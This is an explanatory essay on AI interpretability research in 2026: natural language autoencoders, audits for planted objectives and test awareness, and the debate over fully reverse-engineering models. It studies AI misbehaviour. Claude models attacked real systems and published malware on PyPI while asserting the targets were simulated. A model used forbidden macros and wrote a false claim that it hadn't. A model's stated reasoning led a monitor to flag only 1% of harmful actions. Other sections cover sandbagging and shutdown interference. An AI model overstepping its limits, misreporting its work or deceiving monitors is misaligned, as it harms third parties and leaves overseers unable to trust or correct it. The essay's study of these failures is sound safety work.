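Interpreting features one by one is slow, so Anthropic's researchers also built tools that describe activations in ordinary language. An activation verbalizer is a copy of the language model that receives a set of activations where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. A natural language autoencoder adds a second copy, which receives only this description and estimates the activations from it. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original and estimated activations. The versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the second copy always output the average activation.

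The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activations from must contain much of the same information. But the training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could, for example, have developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse.

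More seriously, the tool produces false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer with more training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, as were claims that recurred at several points in a text compared with those that appeared once. Researchers learned this by checking claims about what the model was reading. They can't check claims about what the model suspects or intends in the same way, even though those matter most for safety.

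The tool's best result came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a native speaker of another language writing in English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples, and found them. This is the most convincing kind of diagnosis, because the search could have found nothing. OpenAI had a comparable success in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to write insecure code, found that it behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations, and traced much of the change to a feature for a "toxic persona".

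Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to look for test awareness that Opus 4.6 hadn't stated. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The tool flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote the test questions to be more realistic, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell. But in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model had written down, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or parts of words from each long response. The measure is therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognizes one.

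The same researchers then returned to the model with the planted objective, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and varying its tools. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could find the objective without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup. When the investigator could search only the early training data, which included the made-up documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder didn't help there and was close to a distraction.

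This is the strongest evidence so far for a reading tool, though the investigator had help that it wouldn't get with an ordinary model. The tool read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had located the relevant feature. The output of a version trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models, though it did mention particular biases. The researchers had also, with good reason, changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. An outside group should repeat the test with its own marking scheme and its own planted fault.

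Another tool from 2026, the Jacobian lens, produces single words. It relies on rates of change, as gradient saliency maps do. Suppose raising an activation by 0.1 raises the model's later score for the word "spider" by 0.3. The lens then gives that activation a weight of 3 for "spider", adds up the weighted activations for each word in the vocabulary, and lists the words with the highest scores. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, lists three requirements for claiming to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify it, evidence that it affects the output, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. The lens's developers tested all three.

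However, single words are hard to interpret. "Real" might mean that the model suspects its surroundings are real, or that it is dismissing the idea. The lens also targets concepts the model can put into words. A model may be unable to describe a trigger planted in it, so both kinds of tool could miss the trigger, but a probe might detect it.

### Investigating real break-ins

These methods had their first serious test outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model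 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this claim on the models' written reasoning. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew the claim and wrote that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude said about its own beliefs. By then, its researchers had several kinds of evidence about Mythos 5.

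| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's written reasoning | It clearly took new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of its actions |
| Showing the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Interrupting the model with questions | It admitted possible harm 13% of the time, or 27% if told that the answer was private |
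| Adding signs that the target was real and rerunning a key step | It wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Template lens, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word | Words like "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control |
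| Natural language autoencoder | 19% of the actions that called the surroundings simulated carried a "this is real" signal |

Most of the case rests on the first four methods, which are black-box. They showed that the model could recognise the evidence, didn't do so during the attack, and carried on when the researchers made the evidence harder to ignore. The two white-box results also support this case, but the company calls them inconclusive by themselves. The autoencoder sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was then writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the description may only have summarised that text.

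The evidence about a second model, which Anthropic used only for research, has a similar weakness. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would never attack a real target and then continued anyway. The autoencoder gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of them. It gave none in the 15 answers to the same question where the model stopped, but this is a weak control because, at the same rate, we would expect fewer than one of those 15 to carry the signal.

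The company wrote that "we trust CoT and follow-up answers the most" (CoT is chain of thought), ranking them above evidence from the model's internals, which a model can't easily fake. Its researchers have more experience interpreting written answers, and the white-box results depend heavily on technical choices. This ranking could change as experience grows.

All of this analysis came after the incidents. The audits before release had not shown that Mythos 5 might behave so badly, partly because no test had combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The company found the incidents without interpretability, three by searching the text of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A natural language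 autoencoder would have been impractical for searches this large, because it generates about 500 words or word-parts for every position it reads and becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 positions even in a single transcript.

White-box methods that take less compute are more likely to work during an attack. The company's cybersecurity classifiers, which it had turned off for the exercises, would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. It also ran probe classifiers on the models' actions alone, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident. But the probes were detecting hacking, which was the assigned task, and they flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, so they could have prevented the damage without revealing that the models were misaligned.

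### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reading a model's chain of thought is the simple baseline for much of this work, and it is sometimes enough to diagnose a problem without examining activations. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a shutdown command to finish a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind read what Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and found that the model was putting the task first because its instructions didn't make the priority clear. The team confirmed this by telling the model that allowing the shutdown came before finishing the task, after which it stopped interfering.

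That approach depends on the model writing down its reasons, and by 2026 there were clear cases of models not doing so. During training, Mythos Preview was supposed to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but when Anthropic ran an activation verbalizer on that line, the output repeatedly referred to fooling one. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning affected the model's behavior.

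Written reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that read it. Anthropic ran one of its Claude-based monitors on the transcript of the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But deleting the reasoning from every transcript wouldn't be a solution, because the same monitor caught the research model mainly because that model's written reasoning identified the harm.

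Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions being tested far more often than earlier models did, according to Anthropic, and its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. A model that says it recognises a test is easier to audit than one that recognises it silently, but the test still reveals less about its ordinary behaviour. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how such changes could make models harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It draws on interviews with 25 experts, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Interviews are a good way to find out how oversight might fail, but they are less reliable for predicting when it might.

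If written reasoning becomes less informative, white-box methods will become more valuable even if they don't improve, because the baseline they are compared against will be worse. But researchers would also lose a way to check the results of those methods. They trust a reading of the activations partly because it agrees with what the model wrote.

### Risk reports and outside checks

Developers come closest to claiming assurance in their risk reports, which argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a cybersecurity blog. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters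 off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and changed the rating to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence. So no interpretability finding drove the change, and whatever internal evidence the company had did not remove the uncertainty, which an assurance tool would have to do.

Nearly all the evidence from audits comes from the company that built both the models and the tools, so outside checks matter a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and an internal Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses both reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Both saw evidence that wasn't public, and they agreed with the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. For the August report, Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check whether the draft was misleading. The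 Next Web reports that this review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own planted-fault exercise and published the results in December 2025. The exercise compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The investigators couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

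METR is now investigating the four break-ins under an agreement with Anthropic that initially runs for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

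## The dispute over fully reverse-engineering models

In nearly all of these audits, researchers learned something useful about one behaviour and left most of the model unexplained. Mechanistic interpretability began with the much larger aim of giving a near-complete account of how a model works. Such an account would be the most direct route to assurance, because people could search it for a dangerous tendency and, if they found none, have good reason to believe the model had none. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned away from this aim over the previous year. In October 2026 a well-known researcher argued that the aim was far closer than the field believed. Two months later Anthropic's team announced that it too had moved towards work with quicker results.

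### Why DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that their team was now working directly on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to go well. They saw real successes in the field, but all of them came from a very incomplete understanding of models. Near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach to them, and their own year of work on sparse autoencoders had not brought it noticeably closer.

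Nanda and colleagues' main example was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against test awareness brought out misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The auditors needed a steering direction that worked, but they didn't need to know how the model computed it. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the original tests had been measuring test awareness rather than alignment. Anthropic didn't go that far, and gave some of the credit to real improvement, but the example does show that partial understanding can be useful.

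Nanda has described his change of mind as a move from a small chance of a huge benefit to a high chance of a medium one. Suppose full reverse-engineering would be worth 100 units of safety and has a 2% chance of working, while a pragmatic programme has a 60% chance of producing 5 units. The pragmatic programme is better, with an expected value of 3 units against 2. If the chance of full reverse-engineering is 4%, its expected value rises to 4 units and it becomes the better choice, but nobody can tell 2% from 4% by looking at the field.

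The team accepted that more ambitious goals might work with enough time and investment, and it did not ask anyone else to stop pursuing them. It also accepted that its own new programme was broader and no longer really mechanistic interpretability. That breadth makes the team's future work harder to score. If the team prevents a disaster by reading a model's chain of thought, for example, people will disagree about whether interpretability had paid off.

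### Proxy tasks and time limits

Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers easily fool themselves, so they recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real safety goal. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident that they had moved towards that goal. Lowering a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error was not a good proxy task, because nobody knew what a lower error was useful for.

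Suppose researchers want models to behave in tests as they do in ordinary use. They could train a model to write careless code except when the prompt looks like a test, then compare ways of bringing out the carelessness during a test. If steering raises the rate of careless code from 5% to 70%, it works, but it is unnecessary if a more realistic prompt raises the rate to 75%. The team therefore recommends trying the simplest method first.

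It still lets researchers explore a question out of curiosity, but only for a fixed period. They then have to stop and find a proxy task that tests what they think they have learned.

In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described this as research grounded in tasks that people can test on today's models. Its main weakness is its reliance on such tasks. A model that researchers trained to be careless may hide its carelessness more crudely than a model that learned to hide something by itself, so a method could work on the first and fail on the second. Proxy tasks also can't cover abilities that no current model has.

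### The argument over curiosity

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major discoveries. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before mechanics existed, and he would have done even worse if he had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Proxy tasks have the same problem, because researchers have to design them using ideas they already have. If safety depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, no proxy task will lead to it.

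Ngo was also worried about newcomers. The older researchers who gave up on a fundamental theory of intelligence at least knew what they were giving up. People who join a field that aims only at modest gains may never learn that anyone attempted more. (He thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the other safety work he had in mind.)

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made a more technical case for ambitious work. He compared it to looking for a bug with a debugger, which lets programmers see everything a program does. Programmers can instead make the program print a few values as it runs. That often works, but it gives them little information at a time and lets them keep their wrong assumptions. Gao also argued that a safety method that works for unknown reasons might stop working on future models without warning, whereas people who understand why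 it works have some idea of what would make it fail.

Gao also had results. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. They could then trace whole circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. But these models need at least a hundred times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same abilities, so companies have little reason to build them.

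Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at DeepMind and so works with Nanda, replied that Ngo was treating a disagreement as a loss of nerve. Shah said that some people believe many modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and don't accept that everyone will die unless someone first works out what intelligence is. In his view, the vast majority of progress in the world has come from modest improvements.

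The history of genomics partly supports both sides. Nobody had planned the PCSK9 cholesterol drugs when Collins made his predictions, which supports Ngo. But only five of the 101 promising discoveries had led to a licensed treatment after two decades. Newton's example is a poor guide to the odds, because people remember him for succeeding and nobody keeps a list of curious people whose questions led nowhere. Ngo may well be right about how the greatest discoveries happen but wrong about what to do before a deadline that could be only a few years away.

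Another commenter asked whether curiosity had also driven the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers had put their curiosity about the mind on hold when they took up deep learning, and had pursued measurable scores instead. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for keeping one approach dominant for so long. Hendrycks has a better claim to foresight than most, because he deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, but the omission was not a forecast with a date and a probability. He had also helped develop a rival approach, which looks for directions in a model's activations without explaining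 the mechanisms behind them. That approach has done fairly well, since DeepMind's favourite example, steering against test awareness, is quite close to it.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In October 2026, the ambitious side got unexpected support. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had abandoned individual neurons because of a mistake. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to combine unrelated concepts at random. If neurons are mostly readable, researchers can reverse-engineer a network without first separating those concepts.

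He and his colleagues at Goodfire audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and each sign can have its own function, so they counted the two "poles" separately. They estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

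In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, then scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. Even by its most generous measure, the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had similar trouble that year with their one-layer model, whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on one scale, because having one main job is a different and probably easier standard, and the models and tools had changed as well.

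Cammarata acknowledges that his figure is rough. It depends on how many of the weak activations the auditors examine and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, for example. He included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture. But a clever person can connect almost any two things by a chain like this. Cammarata's best defence is that he can retrain a network and watch the links form in order,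 which we would not expect if he had invented the chain afterwards.

He also did this with InceptionV1, the old image model in which he and Olah had found some of the original evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After he added ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things.

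One of the field's standard examples of superposition had been a 2019 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one. He now thinks he and Olah misread it, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. Superposition had other support, including experiments on toy models, but this example was weak evidence given how often people repeated it.

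### What the tests have found since

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published more systematic results in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* studied a different Qwen model, built from many "experts", only some of which process each word. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That increase isn't trivial, because by a rule of thumb from OpenAI's early research on scaling, doubling the computing power used in training cuts the loss by 3% to 4%. The damage is therefore very roughly equivalent to giving up most of a doubling.

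AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used each description to predict which passages would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing those passages from random text. This is encouraging, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado but not Utah, and its description says "places in the American West". The description would separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost perfectly, and the test would not reveal that it was wrong about Utah. A harder test required a word-by-word simulation of strong activity. Replacing a deleted neuron's activity with the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The team accepts that some neurons do mix unrelated jobs.

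Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided outside support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written on Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a Gospel author, and in both cases it added the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

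Critics mostly doubted how much this matters. Potts called the essay a hunch, and Hilton put current understanding of top models below 0.01%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda objected that Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nanda also called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

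*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), gives one reason for doubt. It tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each had to keep for every token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
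|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At 286,000 active neurons per token, a 500-token answer involves 143 million activations, each with a label to read. Cammarata's 90% could still be right, since it concerns whether each neuron has one job, not how many are active. But a model made of readable parts can become harder to read as it grows. Tigges and colleagues have shown that AI agents can do much of the reading, but people then also have to trust the agents' summaries.

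### Goodfire's position and OpenAI's interest

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if people believe that models are readable. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked repeatedly with Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information reported on the possible purchase in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work.

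OpenAI has announced a more limited partnership. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, which Goodfire needs more than most because Anthropic is one of its investors and OpenAI considered buying it.

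Altman's interest shows that AI companies badly want what Goodfire offers. It is weak evidence that Goodfire can deliver it, because a chief executive with an unexplained security breach needs the results but doesn't have to produce them, which puts him close to the middle of MacKenzie's certainty trough. The assessments could provide much better evidence if Goodfire publishes what it found by reading neurons and what the other three found without reading them.

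### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2025 Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* called this kind of interpretability research one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". At the time, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits they could see on a prompt of tens of words. At three hours for 30 words, a 10,000-word chain of thought would take 1,000 hours, even if the difficulty didn't grow with length.

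On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

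Nanda's team at DeepMind had come to doubt that the ambitious goal was within reach, while Lindsey mostly stresses that other work has become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. There have also been real incidents to investigate. Anthropic's change is weaker evidence against full reverse-engineering than DeepMind's, because a team can move to urgent work without concluding that its earlier research was hopeless. The two decisions also aren't independent, since both teams had seen much the same results and read each other's work.

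The team is keeping some long-term research, which Lindsey describes as basic science of how models think and generalise (how training on one kind of material changes behaviour elsewhere). Some of this work describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, so it doesn't require explaining every component first.

The new time frame runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems has a 2027 deadline. If the company meets that goal, it will probably have used tools that leave much of the model unexplained.

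### Whether readable neurons would bring assurance closer

Readable neurons would give the field an agreed total against which to measure how much of a model has been explained. The field has lacked such a total because researchers can't count features the way they can count neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, and an auditor could in principle check them all.

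By the same count, if 2% to 4% of the poles are still unexplained, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 remain, and a hidden trigger might need only a few. A rare fault could also lie in the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero. Language models also have attention layers, which move information between words and contain none of the neurons that Goodfire studied.

Even a complete set of correct labels might not reveal a dangerous tendency. Suppose a model deletes incriminating files when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. It might do so with one neuron for unsupervised settings, another for legal trouble and a third for deleting files, all of which an honest model needs too. The danger would come from how the neurons combine, which Cammarata says he is unsure about. He and Hilton can both be right, because a researcher could label 90% of a model's parts and still be unable to explain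 nearly everything the model does with them.

The first practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods and required no training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training, because the auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model.

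Their most useful finding for assurance was about "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on hacking knowledge seemed to hide it instead, and the neurons helped to show how. A developer who took the model's wrong answers as evidence that the knowledge was gone would have been falsely confident. Exposing false confidence is valuable, and much easier than justifying confidence that nothing is wrong.

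### Results that could settle the dispute

Whether neurons are readable should be the easiest part of the dispute to settle. inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study to test the 90% figure. Tigges and colleagues already use random directions as a baseline in part of their work, and a labelling study could go further by not telling raters whether they are looking at a neuron, a random direction or a neuron from an untrained network. Cammarata has a strong case if raters find "one main job" in only 10% of the random directions, but the 90% figure means very little if they find one in 80%.

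Labels also have to work on unfamiliar text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes trying them on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd strings that make models misbehave, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. Safety problems tend to turn up in strange situations, so labels that hold only for ordinary web text would be of little use.

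The decisive experiment for assurance would be a blind trial on large models, some with planted faults. One team would interpret neurons, and another would use probes, conversation and the chain of thought. Each team would estimate the probability that each model was sound. If the neuron team caught nearly all the faults, including some the other team missed, and rarely flagged a sound model as faulty, Nanda would have good reason to reconsider. If their neuron labels were accurate but they did no better than the other team, his judgement that the work is interesting but not a big update would look right.

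No such trial could settle Ngo's argument, because it is about discoveries that nobody can yet describe. But people seeking money for ambitious work could say in advance what would change their minds, such as a large model that still behaves unexpectedly in new situations after all its neurons have been labelled. Otherwise the two sides will disagree about whether a failure in 2028 shows that the goal was hopeless or that researchers gave up too soon.

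## What separated kept promises from broken ones

Funders have to decide what to support before anyone runs the blind trials that could settle the dispute over reverse-engineering. In the meantime, they can check whether older promises that came true already looked different from the broken ones when people made them.

The most useful comparisons are between promises in the same field, where the promoters and funders were much the same. Membranes now supply drinking water but haven't replaced distillation. Geneticists sequenced the human genome ahead of schedule, but the medicine Collins expected for common diseases hadn't arrived by 2010. Diagnosis of single-gene disorders, which relies on much the same technology, did improve, as Evans and colleagues had forecast in 2011.

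### Eleven promises and eight signs

The table scores 11 promises on eight signs, relying as far as possible on what people knew at the time. "Few steps" means few unsolved steps between the technical result and the benefit. "Researchers confident" means the people doing the work were at least as sure as those further from it. A question mark means the record is too thin to judge. The last three rows score interpretability as of December 2026.

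| Promise | Came true? | Test set in advance | Measure tied to benefit | Few steps | Working technique | Outside users | Beats simple baseline | Stable definition | Researchers confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh water from membranes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? |
| Human genome sequence by 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
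| Diagnosis of single-gene disorders | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trillion-dollar nanotechnology market | As worded | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No | ? |
| Membranes in place of distillation | Not so far | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | ? |
| Genetic medicine for common diseases by 2010 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Molecular assemblers | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
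| Fusion reactor by 1998 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pig organs in the 1990s | Decades late | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explainable AI for lay users | Mostly not | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | ? |
| Sparse autoencoders for safety work | Mostly not | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Interpretability: diagnosis | Open | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
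| Interpretability: detection | Open | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Interpretability: assurance | Open | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

If only a clear "yes" counts, three features each match the outcome of all 11 promises: few steps, a working technique and outside users. A measure tied to the benefit matches 10, and a test set in advance and a stable definition match seven each. These scores depend heavily on judgement. If every "partly" also counts as a yes, a working technique and outside users drop to eight matches each, and the measure drops to six.

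### Tests, definitions and measures

Whether a promise included a test is the easiest sign to check, because a forecaster needs only the original document. The genome project had a known length of DNA to read and a deadline, and it succeeded. The fusion planners of 1976 and the company that expected to start pig organ trials in 1996 were just as clear about what they wanted and when, but their promises failed. Evans and colleagues gave no number for single-gene diagnosis and were right. A fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a promise will come true, though without one people may never agree on whether it did.

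Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody had specified how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems is similarly vague, although researchers could test detection by planting faults in models. When researchers use interpretability to diagnose a fault, they can state beforehand what they expect to find if their explanation is right. Using it to provide assurance about a model would require a test that shows serious faults are absent, and nobody has proposed a convincing one.

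We can check whether a definition is stable by comparing what promoters first said with what they later counted. On his slide, for example, Collins counted available tests rather than better health. But a loose definition can also help a promise come true, as it did for the nanotechnology market, and fusion power still hasn't arrived even though the definition of a fusion power plant has hardly changed in 70 years. The definition of interpretability is already widening to include black-box methods such as reading a chain of thought, which affects both diagnosis and detection. Assurance has no settled definition because developers haven't agreed how small a risk must be.

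A measure is tied to the benefit if it would be hard to improve it greatly without helping anyone. The cost of a litre of desalinated water meets this test, as does the share of families who get a diagnosis. Fusion's triple product meets it only in part, because it covers only some of the physics, and reconstruction error does not meet it. The test wrongly predicts whether the nanotechnology promise was kept, because Roco promised a rise in the measure itself, the revenue from whole products.

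The best available measure of detection is the share of planted faults that auditors catch, but it reflects the benefit only to the extent that planted faults resemble natural ones. To measure diagnosis, a laboratory could record every puzzling behaviour it investigates and how often it finds a cause that holds up. Published audits mostly describe selected cases, so they don't provide this success rate.

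### Steps, techniques and users

A forecaster can count the remaining steps by listing everything that must go right after the technical result. The genome project had no remaining steps, because its promise was to produce the sequence itself. An explainable AI system had to produce a faithful explanation, and then its user had to understand it, notice the model's mistake and make a better decision.

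People undercount the steps. A British regulator told Brown and Michael that pig organs had seemed "just round the corner" once researchers got past hyperacute rejection. The regulatory committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone was thinking about whole organs rather than animal cells for treating the brain. A forecaster who surveyed specialists in 1993 would probably have concluded that few steps remained. The fusion planners, by contrast, listed their 21 requirements in advance, so a forecaster could have seen in 1976 that many steps remained.

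Diagnosis has few steps because researchers can test a suspected cause directly. For detection, they must also deal with false alarms and with concepts that no one has named. Assurance requires all of this, and researchers must also know how often their method misses faults that arise naturally.

A working technique means that somebody can already do a small version of what the promise describes. Membranes were supplying Coalinga with water in 1965, whereas nobody had built even a crude assembler by 1986. The technique also has to work on the hard part of the problem, because promoters can nearly always point to something related that already works. Brown and Michael note that people could present pig organs as a modest extension of existing practice, since surgeons had long used pig heart valves. But those valves are chemically treated dead tissue, which largely avoids the immune attack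 that destroys a living kidney.

Diagnosis meets that standard, because researchers have traced real faults, such as Claude answering English questions in Russian, to causes they could check. Detection partly meets it, because probes work well only on concepts somebody thought to look for. Assurance does not meet it, because no working technique provides assurance for even one large model.

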